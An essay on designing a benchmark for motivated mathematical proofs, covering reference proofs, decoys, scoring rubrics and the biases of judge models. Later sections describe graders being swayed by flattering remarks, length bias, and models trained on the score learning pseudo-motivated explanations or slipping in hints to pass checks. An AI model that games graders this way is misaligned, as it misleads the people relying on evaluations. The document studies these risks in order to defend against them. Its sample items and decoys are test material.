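Ellenberg and Gijswijt's solution of the cap-set problem is an extreme case of a proof that is easier to follow than to motivate. The problem is to find how large a set of points can be if no three of them lie on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. We add points digit by digit and keep the remainder of each sum after dividing by 3. Three different points a, b and c lie on a line if a + b = 2c.

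The lists made up only of 0s and 1s contain no line, so a set with no line can have 2ⁿ points. Before 2016, the best upper bound was only a little below 3ⁿ/n, where 3ⁿ is the total number of points. The new proof reduced it to about 2.76ⁿ.

1. Suppose the set A contains no line. Then if a and b are different members of A, a + b never equals 2c for any c in A.
2. Choose a polynomial P that is zero everywhere except at some of the points 2c.
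3. Draw up a table with a row and a column for each member of A, and write P(a + b) in row a and column b. By step 1, every entry off the diagonal is zero.
4. When we expand P(a + b), each term is a product of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b. One of the two has at most half the degree of P. There are relatively few such low-degree parts, so the table is a sum of relatively few simple tables, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. A diagonal table of this kind can have only that many nonzero entries.
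5. If A were too large, P would have enough free coefficients for us to make more of the diagonal entries nonzero, which is a contradiction.

The full proof was three pages long, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Makes Breakthrough in Cap Set Problem*. Hasnain (2016) quotes Gowers saying he understood it in half an hour. Yet Gowers wrote at the time that the method "leaves one wondering how on earth anybody thought of it" (quoted in *Polynomial Prestidigitation*, 2016). He saw it as a challenge to his view that mathematical ideas come from a fairly systematic process.

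The method came from Croot, Lev and Pach, who had just solved a similar problem with the digits 0 to 3. Their first lemma already contains the argument about the table. The lemma is roughly that if a polynomial of low degree is zero at every difference between two distinct members of a large enough set, it must also be zero at 0. The proof is short, but it is hard to see why anyone would look for such a statement.

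Croot, Lev and Pach's later survey, *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem* (2024), relates their work to a theorem of Noga Alon's. To use that theorem, one expresses a problem in terms of a low-degree polynomial that is zero at certain points, then shows that a polynomial of that degree can't be zero at all of them. This gives a reason to try polynomials, but not to halve the degree. The post *Polynomial Prestidigitation* traces the halving to Roman Smolensky's work on the limits of simple computer circuits, and one commenter had thought of Smolensky's proof immediately after reading the original paper. But that doesn't explain why someone working on sets without lines would think of circuits.

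Terence Tao's reformulation is a more natural starting point. It begins with a function of three points that is 1 if they add up to zero and 0 otherwise. (Since 2c is the same as −c here, three points on a line add up to zero.) On a set without lines, the function is 1 only when the three points are identical, so it is a three-dimensional version of a diagonal table. The solver can then look for a three-dimensional version of the argument about simple tables. A motivated proof doesn't have to be historically accurate, so it can start this way even though Tao found the reformulation after seeing the other proofs.

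None of these accounts would fully satisfy someone who had never seen an argument with polynomials. The theorem is also famous, and mathematicians have published attempts to motivate its proof, so it would be a poor choice for the main score. Examiners could still ask about part of the proof. They could give the model steps 1 to 3 and the standard facts about tables, then ask why it is worth splitting the terms of P(a + b). This question has a definite answer, because a diagonal table with many nonzero entries can't be a sum of only a few simple tables.

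### More than one origin for the same step

*Examples of motivated proofs* points out that a proof can have more than one motivation, just as a theorem can have more than one proof. The five-point colouring is an example. No point is special, so we might try the most symmetrical arrangement, with the points at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each line is then either a side or a diagonal, so there are only two lengths. Giving each length its own colour produces the same colouring as before.

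The argument from symmetry is a perfectly good origin, but it gives no hint of what happens if we change the theorem to six points. Each point then has five lines, at least three of which must share a colour, so step 2 of the first derivation shows that no suitable colouring exists.

An item should therefore list every sound origin its makers can think of, with the context each one needs, and state what any acceptable account must establish. For the colouring, an account must give a reason to try a loop through all five points. If a model offers a sound origin that isn't on the list, the makers should add it and publish a new version of the item, so that the test doesn't reward models for thinking like its makers.

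Reference proofs need proofreading too. Besides the sign error in the nilpotent theorem, the motivated proof of Cantor's theorem in the paper by Frieder and colleagues ends with the set {x ∈ X : x ∉ X}, which is always empty. It should be {x ∈ X : x ∉ f(x)}. The proof about totients has 1 − p where it should have 1 − 1/p. A human reader will probably correct these errors without noticing, but a judge model that compares answers with the reference might mark a correct answer wrong.

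### Writing decoys

Decoys should share the length and chatty tone of motivated proofs. The 2024 trial used Llama's failed attempts, but Frieder and colleagues suggest that people could also write decoys with care. A decoy for the five-point theorem might read:

> We don't know which colouring to choose, so let's think about what it should look like. Neither colour is special, so it seems fair to give each five of the ten lines. A pentagon has five points and five sides, so let's colour its sides red and the other lines blue.

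Everything before the pentagon is reasonable, and the colouring works, but the text gives no reason to choose the pentagon. There are six essentially different ways to place five lines among five points, and four of them contain a triangle.

Decoys need checking as much as reference proofs do, because one more sentence, such as a remark about symmetry, can turn a decoy into a sound account. Someone who hasn't seen the label should try to defend each decoy, and the test's makers should discard any that a reasonable reader could accept.

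The easiest way to produce a matching decoy is to copy the motivated proof and break one link in it. The writer can replace a reason with a true but irrelevant remark, or keep the reason and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The decoy then has almost the same length and tone as the original, and the writer knows exactly where it fails. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use a similar method to test proof checking. In one of their tasks, about half of 200 proofs contain deliberate errors, and the model has to decide whether each proof is correct and, if it isn't, find the exact source of an error. A judge of motivation could likewise be asked to identify the sentence where a decoy fails.

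The collection should also include some short, dry motivated proofs, so that length isn't a clue. If several models write the machine-made decoys, a judge's preference for its own style will bias the results less. As a final check, the makers could train a simple program to separate the motivated proofs from the decoys using only word counts and common phrases. If it does much better than chance, the decoys can still be recognized by their style.

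### After the reference proofs become public

Publishing the reference proofs lets other people examine them, but models could then learn them in training. Frieder and colleagues recommend keeping part of any large dataset private and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. The private items must match the public ones in subject, difficulty and proof technique, or a gap in scores could mean only that one part is harder. Good matches are hard to find, because each private problem should resemble a public one without being the same problem with different numbers.

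This comparison can detect only large gaps. With 50 items in each part, a model that scored 80% on the public items and 60% on the hidden ones would probably have seen the public ones, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. A gap of 10 points would be weak evidence. Testing a model through a company's website or programming interface also exposes the hidden items to that company, which might later train on them, so test makers should replace hidden items regularly. Abouzaid and colleagues keep their formal benchmark separate from public experiments, for which they planned a smaller collection of problems.

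Recent theorems are another source of fresh items, but a recent paper may not contain a new idea. Gowers recalls that many early AI "solutions" to Erdős problems consisted of noticing that the answer was already in the literature. Item writers would have to search for earlier explanations of the key step as well as earlier proofs.

Altered statements take less work to write. Changing five points to six takes a moment, and a model that has memorized the published account still has to work out which parts still hold. The alterations are best kept private, because a published alteration soon becomes another example for models to learn.

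### Who confirms that a proof is motivated

Frieder and colleagues propose a questionnaire for the makers of mathematical datasets. The makers would say whether the proofs are motivated and, if so, answer "Who confirmed that they are motivated?" They would also report who rated the difficulty and on what scale, how detailed the proofs are, and how many people checked them and by what procedure.

The questionnaire has no question about the intended reader, although by Morris's definition a proof is motivated only relative to a context. Makers should also state the context, how many people judged each proof, how often they agreed before discussing it, and whether they knew the author's label for it.

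An expert can confirm that the mathematics is right, but may misjudge what a student would find puzzling. It would be better to ask people who have the stated context. Some would read the conventional proof and try to explain where the key step came from. If most of them can, the step isn't mysterious enough to test. Others would read the motivated proof and then try an altered version of the theorem. If they make no progress, the reference proof may not have conveyed the idea. With six readers per item and half an hour each, 100 items would take 300 hours. That is a lot of time, but nobody has yet tested Morris's judgments about readers this way, so the results would be useful in their own right.

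### Existing accounts of discovery

The test's makers could take rules of thumb for the contexts from the Tricki, an online collection of problem-solving techniques. It is less useful as a source of finished reference proofs because it describes methods that work on many problems.

*Examples of motivated proofs* is closer to what a benchmark needs. It links to 20 files on topics such as Lagrange's theorem about groups and the irrationality of √2. Gowers's group tried several layouts and found that numbered steps, each followed by a comment on its motivation, balanced clarity and effort well. Because some files are incomplete and all are public, they would serve better as models for writers than as test items.

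Records of people at work show what they tried before they succeeded. These include Gowers's videos and the Polymath projects, which grew out of a January 2009 blog post. As Scientific American recounts, Gowers asked whether his readers could solve a hard problem together in the comments, with the creative process open to everyone. *CrowdMath* (2026) is a dataset of similar discussions from an online research programme open to school and university students. Its labels mark the post that began the discussion leading to a proof, posts that contributed an idea, lemma or question, and posts that found an error in a claimed proof. A writer could use these labels to trace a key step back to where it was first suggested. The writer would still need to edit the false starts heavily, keeping only those that, like Pólya's first attempt at Carleman's inequality, point towards the solution.

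AI systems can now produce such records too. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a research system that logs why it changed each intermediate goal. When an attempt fails, the system is meant to separate the conditions the theorem imposes from those that only the attempted proof introduced. Pólya's multipliers come from this kind of distinction, since Carleman's inequality doesn't require the solver to average the original terms. Such logs could provide plenty of new material, but a model's stated reasons may be rationalizations, so people would have to check that each reason leads to the next goal.

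Models could also help write the reference proofs. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, a model drafted a summary of each proof from the original paper and a verified formal version. An expert then checked that the summary was complete enough and faithful to the paper's strategy. The same procedure would save time here, but faithfulness to the paper wouldn't be enough. If the paper doesn't explain where its key lemma came from, the model would have to supply an explanation, and the expert would have to check that it isn't pseudo-motivation.

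## Scoring an account of where a step came from

Once examiners have a theorem and its reference proofs, they need a rule for scoring a model's answer. Frieder and colleagues wanted to wait until models could reliably recognise motivated proofs before designing such a measure, and nobody seems to have published one since. The scheme below is therefore a proposal, though it borrows from existing work on grading proofs.

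### Four questions about each key step

The grader checks correctness first and gives no marks for motivation if the proof is wrong. When Petrov and colleagues built ProofRank, they found that models that failed to solve a problem often wrote elegant-looking but incorrect proofs. Including these proofs in the comparisons lowered 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models, because their correct proofs were then compared with simpler wrong ones.

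If the proof is correct, the grader asks four questions about each key step.

1. Does the answer make clear what the step is for?
2. Does it offer an origin for the step?
3. Is the origin sound, meaning that its claims are true and its reasoning is valid?
4. Does the origin lead to the step, meaning that it gives a reason to choose this step over the obvious alternatives?

Questions 1 and 2 come from Morris's conditions that a reader can identify the task and the origin of every step. Questions 3 and 4 separate two failures from the 2024 trial. Llama's account of Cantor's set is unsound because it is contradictory. o1-preview's account contains nothing false, but it doesn't lead to the step.

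It is better to give one mark for the task and three for the origin, and to award those three only if the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all "yes". An account that is true but irrelevant then scores no more than a bare answer. If each "yes" earned one mark, the same account would score three out of four.

A proof with several key steps also needs a rule for combining their scores. If a proof explains the origin of four of its five key steps, its average score is 3.4 out of 4, which looks good even if the unexplained step is as important as Pólya's multipliers. Scoring the proof by its worst step, which gives it a 1, is closer to Morris's definition because she requires every step to be clear.

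However, the worst-step rule is more sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects one sound account in ten, a proof with five well-explained steps has a 59% chance of getting full marks, whereas its average score falls by less than a tenth. The worst-step score works well for items with one or two key steps, but longer proofs should get both scores. Examiners should choose the key steps themselves. Otherwise, a model could raise its average by adding steps that are easy to explain.

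If a model finds a different proof, the grader has to identify the key steps in that proof instead. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model trained to write proofs, includes a grading prompt for a similar problem. Under this prompt, the grader puts mathematical validity first, treats the marking scheme as advisory, and uses the reference solution as one example of a sufficient answer. Graders could treat a list of known origins the same way.

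### Marking four answers

The theorem about nilpotent elements makes a good worked example. If xʳ = 0 in a commutative ring, then 1 + x has an inverse, namely

y = 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹

The key step is the choice of y. A model might answer in any of these ways.

- It states y and multiplies out to confirm that (1 + x)y = 1.
- It writes that the powers of x eventually vanish, so it is natural to consider an alternating sum. It then states y and checks it.
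- It looks for an inverse of the form a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ, multiplies by 1 + x, and chooses m and the coefficients to make the product 1.
- It recalls that 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − … for small numbers x. It points out that here the terms from xʳ onwards are zero, so the series stops, and it tries the terms that remain.

| Answer | Task clear | Origin offered | Sound | Leads to y | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
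| Bare answer | Yes | No | – | – | 1 |
| Vanishing powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Coefficient search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Geometric series | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a reader who knows the series | 4 |

The remark about vanishing powers is true, but it is just as good a reason to try 1 + x + x² + … + xʳ⁻¹, which usually fails. With x = 2 modulo 8, where x³ = 0, the alternating sum 1 − 2 + 4 gives 3, which is the inverse of 3. With every sign positive, the sum is 7, and 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 5 instead of 1.

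The coefficient search in the paper by Frieder and colleagues deserves full marks only after we correct a sign error. The paper prints aₖ = aₖ₋₁ instead of aₖ = −aₖ₋₁, which makes every coefficient 1 and produces the sum that fails. A sensible grader would treat this as a misprint, but a very strict one could reject the whole account as unsound.

The paper also says that the coefficients "must" satisfy these conditions, which is slightly too strong. With x = 2 modulo 8, 1 + x is its own inverse, but its coefficients, 1 and 1, don't satisfy the conditions. The conditions are still sufficient, which is all a solver looking for one inverse needs. Graders should therefore check whether an origin gives a good reason to take the step, without requiring it to rule out every other step.

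### Whether a remembered series is an origin

The geometric series is the hard case, because the model recalls a formula that already contains the answer. Someone who wants a test of reasoning may feel that recalling the formula is just another way of announcing y.

By Morris's definition, it is a legitimate origin for anyone who already knows the series. Most people who study commutative rings do, for reasons unrelated to nilpotent elements. Noticing that the series might help here is an ordinary mathematical idea, much like noticing that an unfamiliar expression is a quadratic.

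The account does need to explain why the series carries over. With ordinary numbers, the series has no sum when x = 2, since the running totals of 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + … swing ever more widely. Modulo 8, every term from 8 onwards is zero, so only 1 − 2 + 4 is left. A model that cites the series without mentioning that the later terms are zero gives a reason to try y but leaves out the one place where the theorem's hypothesis matters.

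A workable rule is to accept a remembered fact if the item's stated context includes it and a solver could know it without having seen this theorem. The rule excludes "it is well known that y is the inverse of 1 + x" but allows the series. Examiners who want to see the model search for the coefficients can leave the series out of the context if they tell the model beforehand.

The rule also helps with the disputed proof from the 2024 trial, which mentions geometric progressions only while checking y. The proof gets one mark here because it doesn't present the series as the reason for choosing y. The scheme is stricter than Morris's definition because it counts only what the answer contains, while the definition also counts what a typical reader can work out.

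### Removing the witness

Two further proposed checks would rely less on a grader's taste, but nobody appears to have tried either on accounts of where a step came from.

The removal check tests whether an account helps someone find the witness. Examiners delete the witness and everything after it, then give the theorem and the remaining text to independent solvers, who can be people or other models. They give other solvers only the theorem. If the account is good, the solvers who read it should find the witness more often. Mask-Proof also hides part of a proof, but it scores the model that restores the missing formula, whereas this check would score the text before the missing part.

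The solver must not be too strong. A current frontier model will find the inverse of 1 + x every time, so no account could improve its results. Examiners would need a weaker model or a harder theorem, so that the solver succeeds perhaps one time in five without help. If a good account raised this to one in two, 50 attempts with it and 50 without would almost certainly reveal the difference.

Where the examiners cut the text also matters. If they cut it after the coefficient search, the account already gives a₀, the rule for the signs and the last power of x, so the solver only has to copy out the result. It is fairer to cut it after the decision to look for a combination of powers of x and multiply it by 1 + x, because the solver then still has to find the coefficients.

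A more serious weakness of the removal check is that a hint can be useful without being justified. The check detects accounts that contain nothing useful, but not accounts that include the answer without explaining where it came from. The account based on vanishing powers would probably pass, because the words "alternating sum" almost reveal y. o1-preview's account of Cantor's set would probably pass too, although it gives no reason for considering whether x belongs to f(x).

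### Changing the theorem

The transfer check deals with smuggled answers by changing the theorem. An account that really explains y should also help with a similar problem, such as finding the inverse of u + x when u has an inverse and xʳ = 0.

The coefficient search still works. We multiply b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + … by u + x and make the result 1, which requires ub₀ = 1 and ubₖ + bₖ₋₁ = 0. Hence b₀ = u⁻¹, and each later coefficient is −u⁻¹ times the one before. The inverse is

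u⁻¹ − u⁻²x + u⁻³x² − … ± u⁻ʳxʳ⁻¹

The geometric series works too. We write u + x as u(1 + u⁻¹x). Since u⁻¹x is also nilpotent, we can expand as before and divide by u.

To test this modulo 8, take u = 3 and x = 2. Then u⁻¹ = 3, since 3 × 3 leaves remainder 1, and the formula gives 3 − 2 + 12 = 13, which leaves remainder 5. This is the correct inverse of u + x = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves remainder 1. A solver who had learned only to write down an alternating sum of powers of x would answer 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, which is wrong because 5 × 3 = 15 leaves remainder 7.

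A second change to the problem distinguishes the two sound accounts. Suppose that x² = x instead of xʳ = 0, and that 2 has an inverse. The geometric series becomes 1 − x + x − x + …, whose partial sums alternate between 1 and 1 − x. The coefficient search still works, and it needs only two terms because every positive power of x equals x. Multiplying a + bx by 1 + x gives a + (a + 2b)x, so a = 1 and b = −1/2, and the inverse is 1 − x/2. For example, x = 6 satisfies x² = x modulo 15. Here 1 + x = 7, and the formula gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is 13 modulo 15. The product 7 × 13 = 91 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15.

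This shows that the coefficient search explains more than the series, though it doesn't make the series a bad origin for the original theorem. A program can mark the answers, so nobody has to judge which account feels more natural.

The solver must again be independent of the model that wrote the account. Otherwise, a capable model could solve the new problem from scratch without using its own explanation. Examiners should also compare solvers given the account with solvers given only the original theorem and the formula for y, because dividing by u reduces the u + x problem to the original one, and some solvers will manage that without an explanation.

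A sound account of where a step came from can fail the transfer check if the problem is changed too much. The symmetry argument for the five-point colouring was sound but did not help with six points. A failed transfer is therefore a reason to examine the account more closely, while a successful one is good evidence for it.

### How well judge models grade proofs

Both checks take many attempts per item, so a large benchmark would still rely on judge models for most of its marking. Almost all the evidence on how well these models grade proofs is about correctness, which should be easier to agree on than motivation.

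*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared judge models with experts on 435 solutions to competition problems, marked from 0 to 7. With only general instructions, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, the average error fell to 0.96, and taking the median of five runs reduced it to 0.93. That put o3 within one point of the experts 78% of the time. Experts who marked the same solution were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

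The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Without either, o3 overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average, apparently because it couldn't assess their partial progress. A judge of motivation would probably have the same trouble without a statement of what an acceptable account must establish.

Deliberately flawed proofs are harder to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, much as a benchmark maker would to create decoys. They used a weighted kappa to measure agreement in grading. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences most. Two experts reached 0.76 on the 48 flawed solutions. The models tested stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53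 without those aids.

Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a proof passes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad solutions with access to a reference solution. When a proof needed all three models' approval to pass, the panel agreed with human graders 88% of the time, compared with 66% for failing every proof. The human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs the panel passed. Under a majority vote, that share rose to about one in four, but the panel rejected far fewer good proofs.

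The unanimous rule seems better for motivated proofs, because accepting pseudo-motivation does more damage than rejecting an occasional good account. But the rule doesn't protect against a weakness that all three judges share, such as a preference for friendly explanations.

### Length, style and order

Such shared weaknesses are common. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judge models with people on 2,205 pairs of general responses in seven languages. Ten of the judges chose the longer response more often than people did. The judges also tended to favour the first response, and most of those tested on responses from their own model family preferred those responses. The responses weren't proofs, but a motivated proof is usually longer than a conventional one, so a preference for length could be mistaken for an ability to recognise motivation.

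Asking a judge to explain its verdict doesn't solve the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts, and that asking for reasons didn't consistently improve agreement. A judge of motivated proofs could therefore produce a pseudo-motivation for its mark.

Proof graders have related biases. Ma and colleagues examined their system's mistakes and found that it overrated solutions that copied the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated techniques, even when the central claims were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but scored o3's almost exactly right.

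*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions of mathematics problems. The remarks flattered the judge, stressed the writer's effort, or suggested that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 judges were susceptible, with scores rising by up to 8%. The effect also appeared when judges compared two solutions, and it persisted despite prompts designed to counter it. The increases were mostly small, but an account of a step's origin leaves much more room for persuasion than a calculation does. Phrases such as "it is natural to consider" and "the key insight is" could have a similar effect without looking like persuasion.

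*BiasScope* (2026), a study of how to detect such biases, describes another, in which judges may look only at whether the conclusion is right and overlook fallacies in the reasoning. The witness in a pseudo-motivated proof is always right, because the grader has already checked it, so this bias makes it difficult for the judge to criticise the bad argument given for it.

Examiners can reduce these effects by varying the order of each pair, matching the lengths of decoys and motivated proofs, and using judges from several model families. They could also delete phrases of approval, such as "it is natural to consider", before marking. Without that phrase, the account based on vanishing powers is a fact followed by a formula, and the gap between them is easier to see.

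### Pairs, rubrics, panels and moves

Frieder and colleagues recommend asking a judge to choose between two proofs, although in their trial this helped only Llama. Petrov and colleagues found stronger support for this method. When GPT-OSS-120B compared two proofs, it agreed with human preferences 82% of the time about which needed less calculation and 85% of the time about which was easier to follow. When it scored each proof from 0 to 10 instead, agreement was only 67% and 66%.

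Ma and colleagues got the opposite result for correctness when they had o3 pick the best of 16 proofs of the same theorem. Scoring each proof separately with a marking scheme worked better than either kind of tournament. The proofs chosen this way averaged 4.14 points out of 7, against 4.62 for a perfect choice. A likely reason is that their marking schemes listed what each particular proof had to achieve, whereas a judge using a general scale must decide what a 6 or a 7 means. The four questions are also a general scale, unless the item states what an acceptable origin must explain. For the nilpotent theorem, it must explain the use of powers of x, the alternating signs and the last term.

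Pairwise choice also can't show whether either proof is good enough, because a judge given two pseudo-motivated accounts still has to pick one. The method is better suited to ranking models or testing a judge with decoys than to grading a single proof.

It is less clear whether one judge should answer all four questions together. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general judge agreed poorly with people and replaced it with five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different faults in the steps. Together, the five agreed closely with human labels on 80 examples. Mikhailov and colleagues found no such benefit from judging criteria separately, and every judge did worse when also asked to give reasons. Judging whether an origin is sound is more like checking for the precise faults in the inequality study, so it probably deserves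 its own judge. Whether the origin leads to the step may be harder to judge separately.

Human panels are still needed to establish the right marks. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded model proofs, people judged anonymised proofs as correct or incorrect and justified each verdict in writing. They could also mark a case as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. Judging motivation would surely produce more uncertain cases, but perhaps not unmanageably many. Petrov and colleagues asked people which of two proofs was more insightful, meaning it introduced ideas or techniques the reader could use elsewhere. They agreed 85% of the time, with a pair counted as half an agreement when only one person had a preference. An outside annotator agreed with the researchers somewhat less often than the researchers agreed with each other, though on only 22 pairs.

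A panel can't mark every answer. If ten models each answer 100 items and two people spend ten minutes each on every answer, the marking takes 333 person-hours. A panel could instead mark a random sample and every answer on which the judge models disagree.

If a model had to build its proof from a fixed set of moves, a grader could check the moves instead of judging prose. *SCOPE* (2026) shows how this works for ordinary theorem proving. A small language model chooses from 194 operators, a symbolic engine carries out each one, and Lean checks the resulting proof, so fluent writing has no effect on the result. SCOPE's operators are meant only to produce correct proofs, so Gowers's platform would need moves that also rule out unmotivated steps.

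The coefficient search fits such a system well. The solver leaves the inverse unspecified, builds an expression from 1 and x, multiplies, and uses xʳ = 0 when the conditions conflict. The geometric series is again awkward. Move-based checking would cover the other steps, but a person or a judge model would have to decide whether the series is an obvious theorem to try.

### Training on the score

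A score that works as a test may stop working once developers train models to raise it. Even without training, when Petrov and colleagues told models to write as concisely as possible, conciseness ratings rose sharply, but the typical model's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points because models skipped essential steps. A model under pressure to sound motivated could similarly focus on the explanation and neglect the proof.

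Suppose a model writes a sound account 20% of the time and a pseudo-motivated one otherwise, and the judge accepts 90% of the sound accounts and 30% of the others. Out of 100 answers, the judge rewards 18 sound accounts and 24 pseudo-motivated ones. More than half of the rewards therefore reinforce pseudo-motivated accounts, even though the judge is right about most answers. If the judge accepted only 5% of the pseudo-motivated accounts, they would receive 4 of the 22 rewards.

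Developers could deduct marks for a bad account so that bluffing lowers a model's expected score. If an accepted account earns three marks and the judge accepts 30% of bluffs, the penalty would have to exceed 1.3 marks. With a judge like Llama 3.2, which accepted 12 of 15 decoys in the 2024 trial, it would have to exceed 12 marks. A penalty that large would also teach models never to risk giving an account, since the judge sometimes rejects good ones.

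The reward in training often comes from another language model that scores responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that these reward models share the judges' bias toward longer responses. Training on their scores would probably make accounts longer before it made them better.

Explanations written after the fact are another risk. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), on proving properties of an operating-system kernel, gives a model single steps from existing proofs and asks it to explain the reasoning behind each step and its role in the larger proof. It then uses these explanations as example chains of thought. This may be a good way to help a model write formal proofs, but it is riskier as training for motivated proofs, because a writer who starts from a step that already works can describe what it does without giving any reason to choose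 it.

Decoys can reveal some of this damage. Before each round of training, developers can measure how many decoys the judge accepts, and stop using the judge if the number is too high. They also need to keep making new decoys, because training will produce kinds of pseudo-motivation that the old ones don't resemble. The best source is the trained model. When the judge marks one of its accounts highly but the account fails the removal or transfer check, a person can check whether the account is empty and, if it is, add it to the decoys.

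The two checks would also show whether a rising score reflects better accounts. If the judge's average mark goes from 40% to 90% during training, but independent solvers do no better with the new accounts than with the old ones, the model has learned to get higher marks without writing more useful accounts.

The checks are safer as audits than as part of the reward. A model rewarded for passing the removal check could learn to slip in hints such as "alternating sum". A model rewarded for passing the u + x version of the transfer check could learn to include the formula for u + x in every account, without explaining where that formula comes from either. Testing the model with a change it hasn't trained on, such as replacing xʳ = 0 with x² = x, would catch this, because the formula would no longer apply and only an account of how to find the coefficients would still help.
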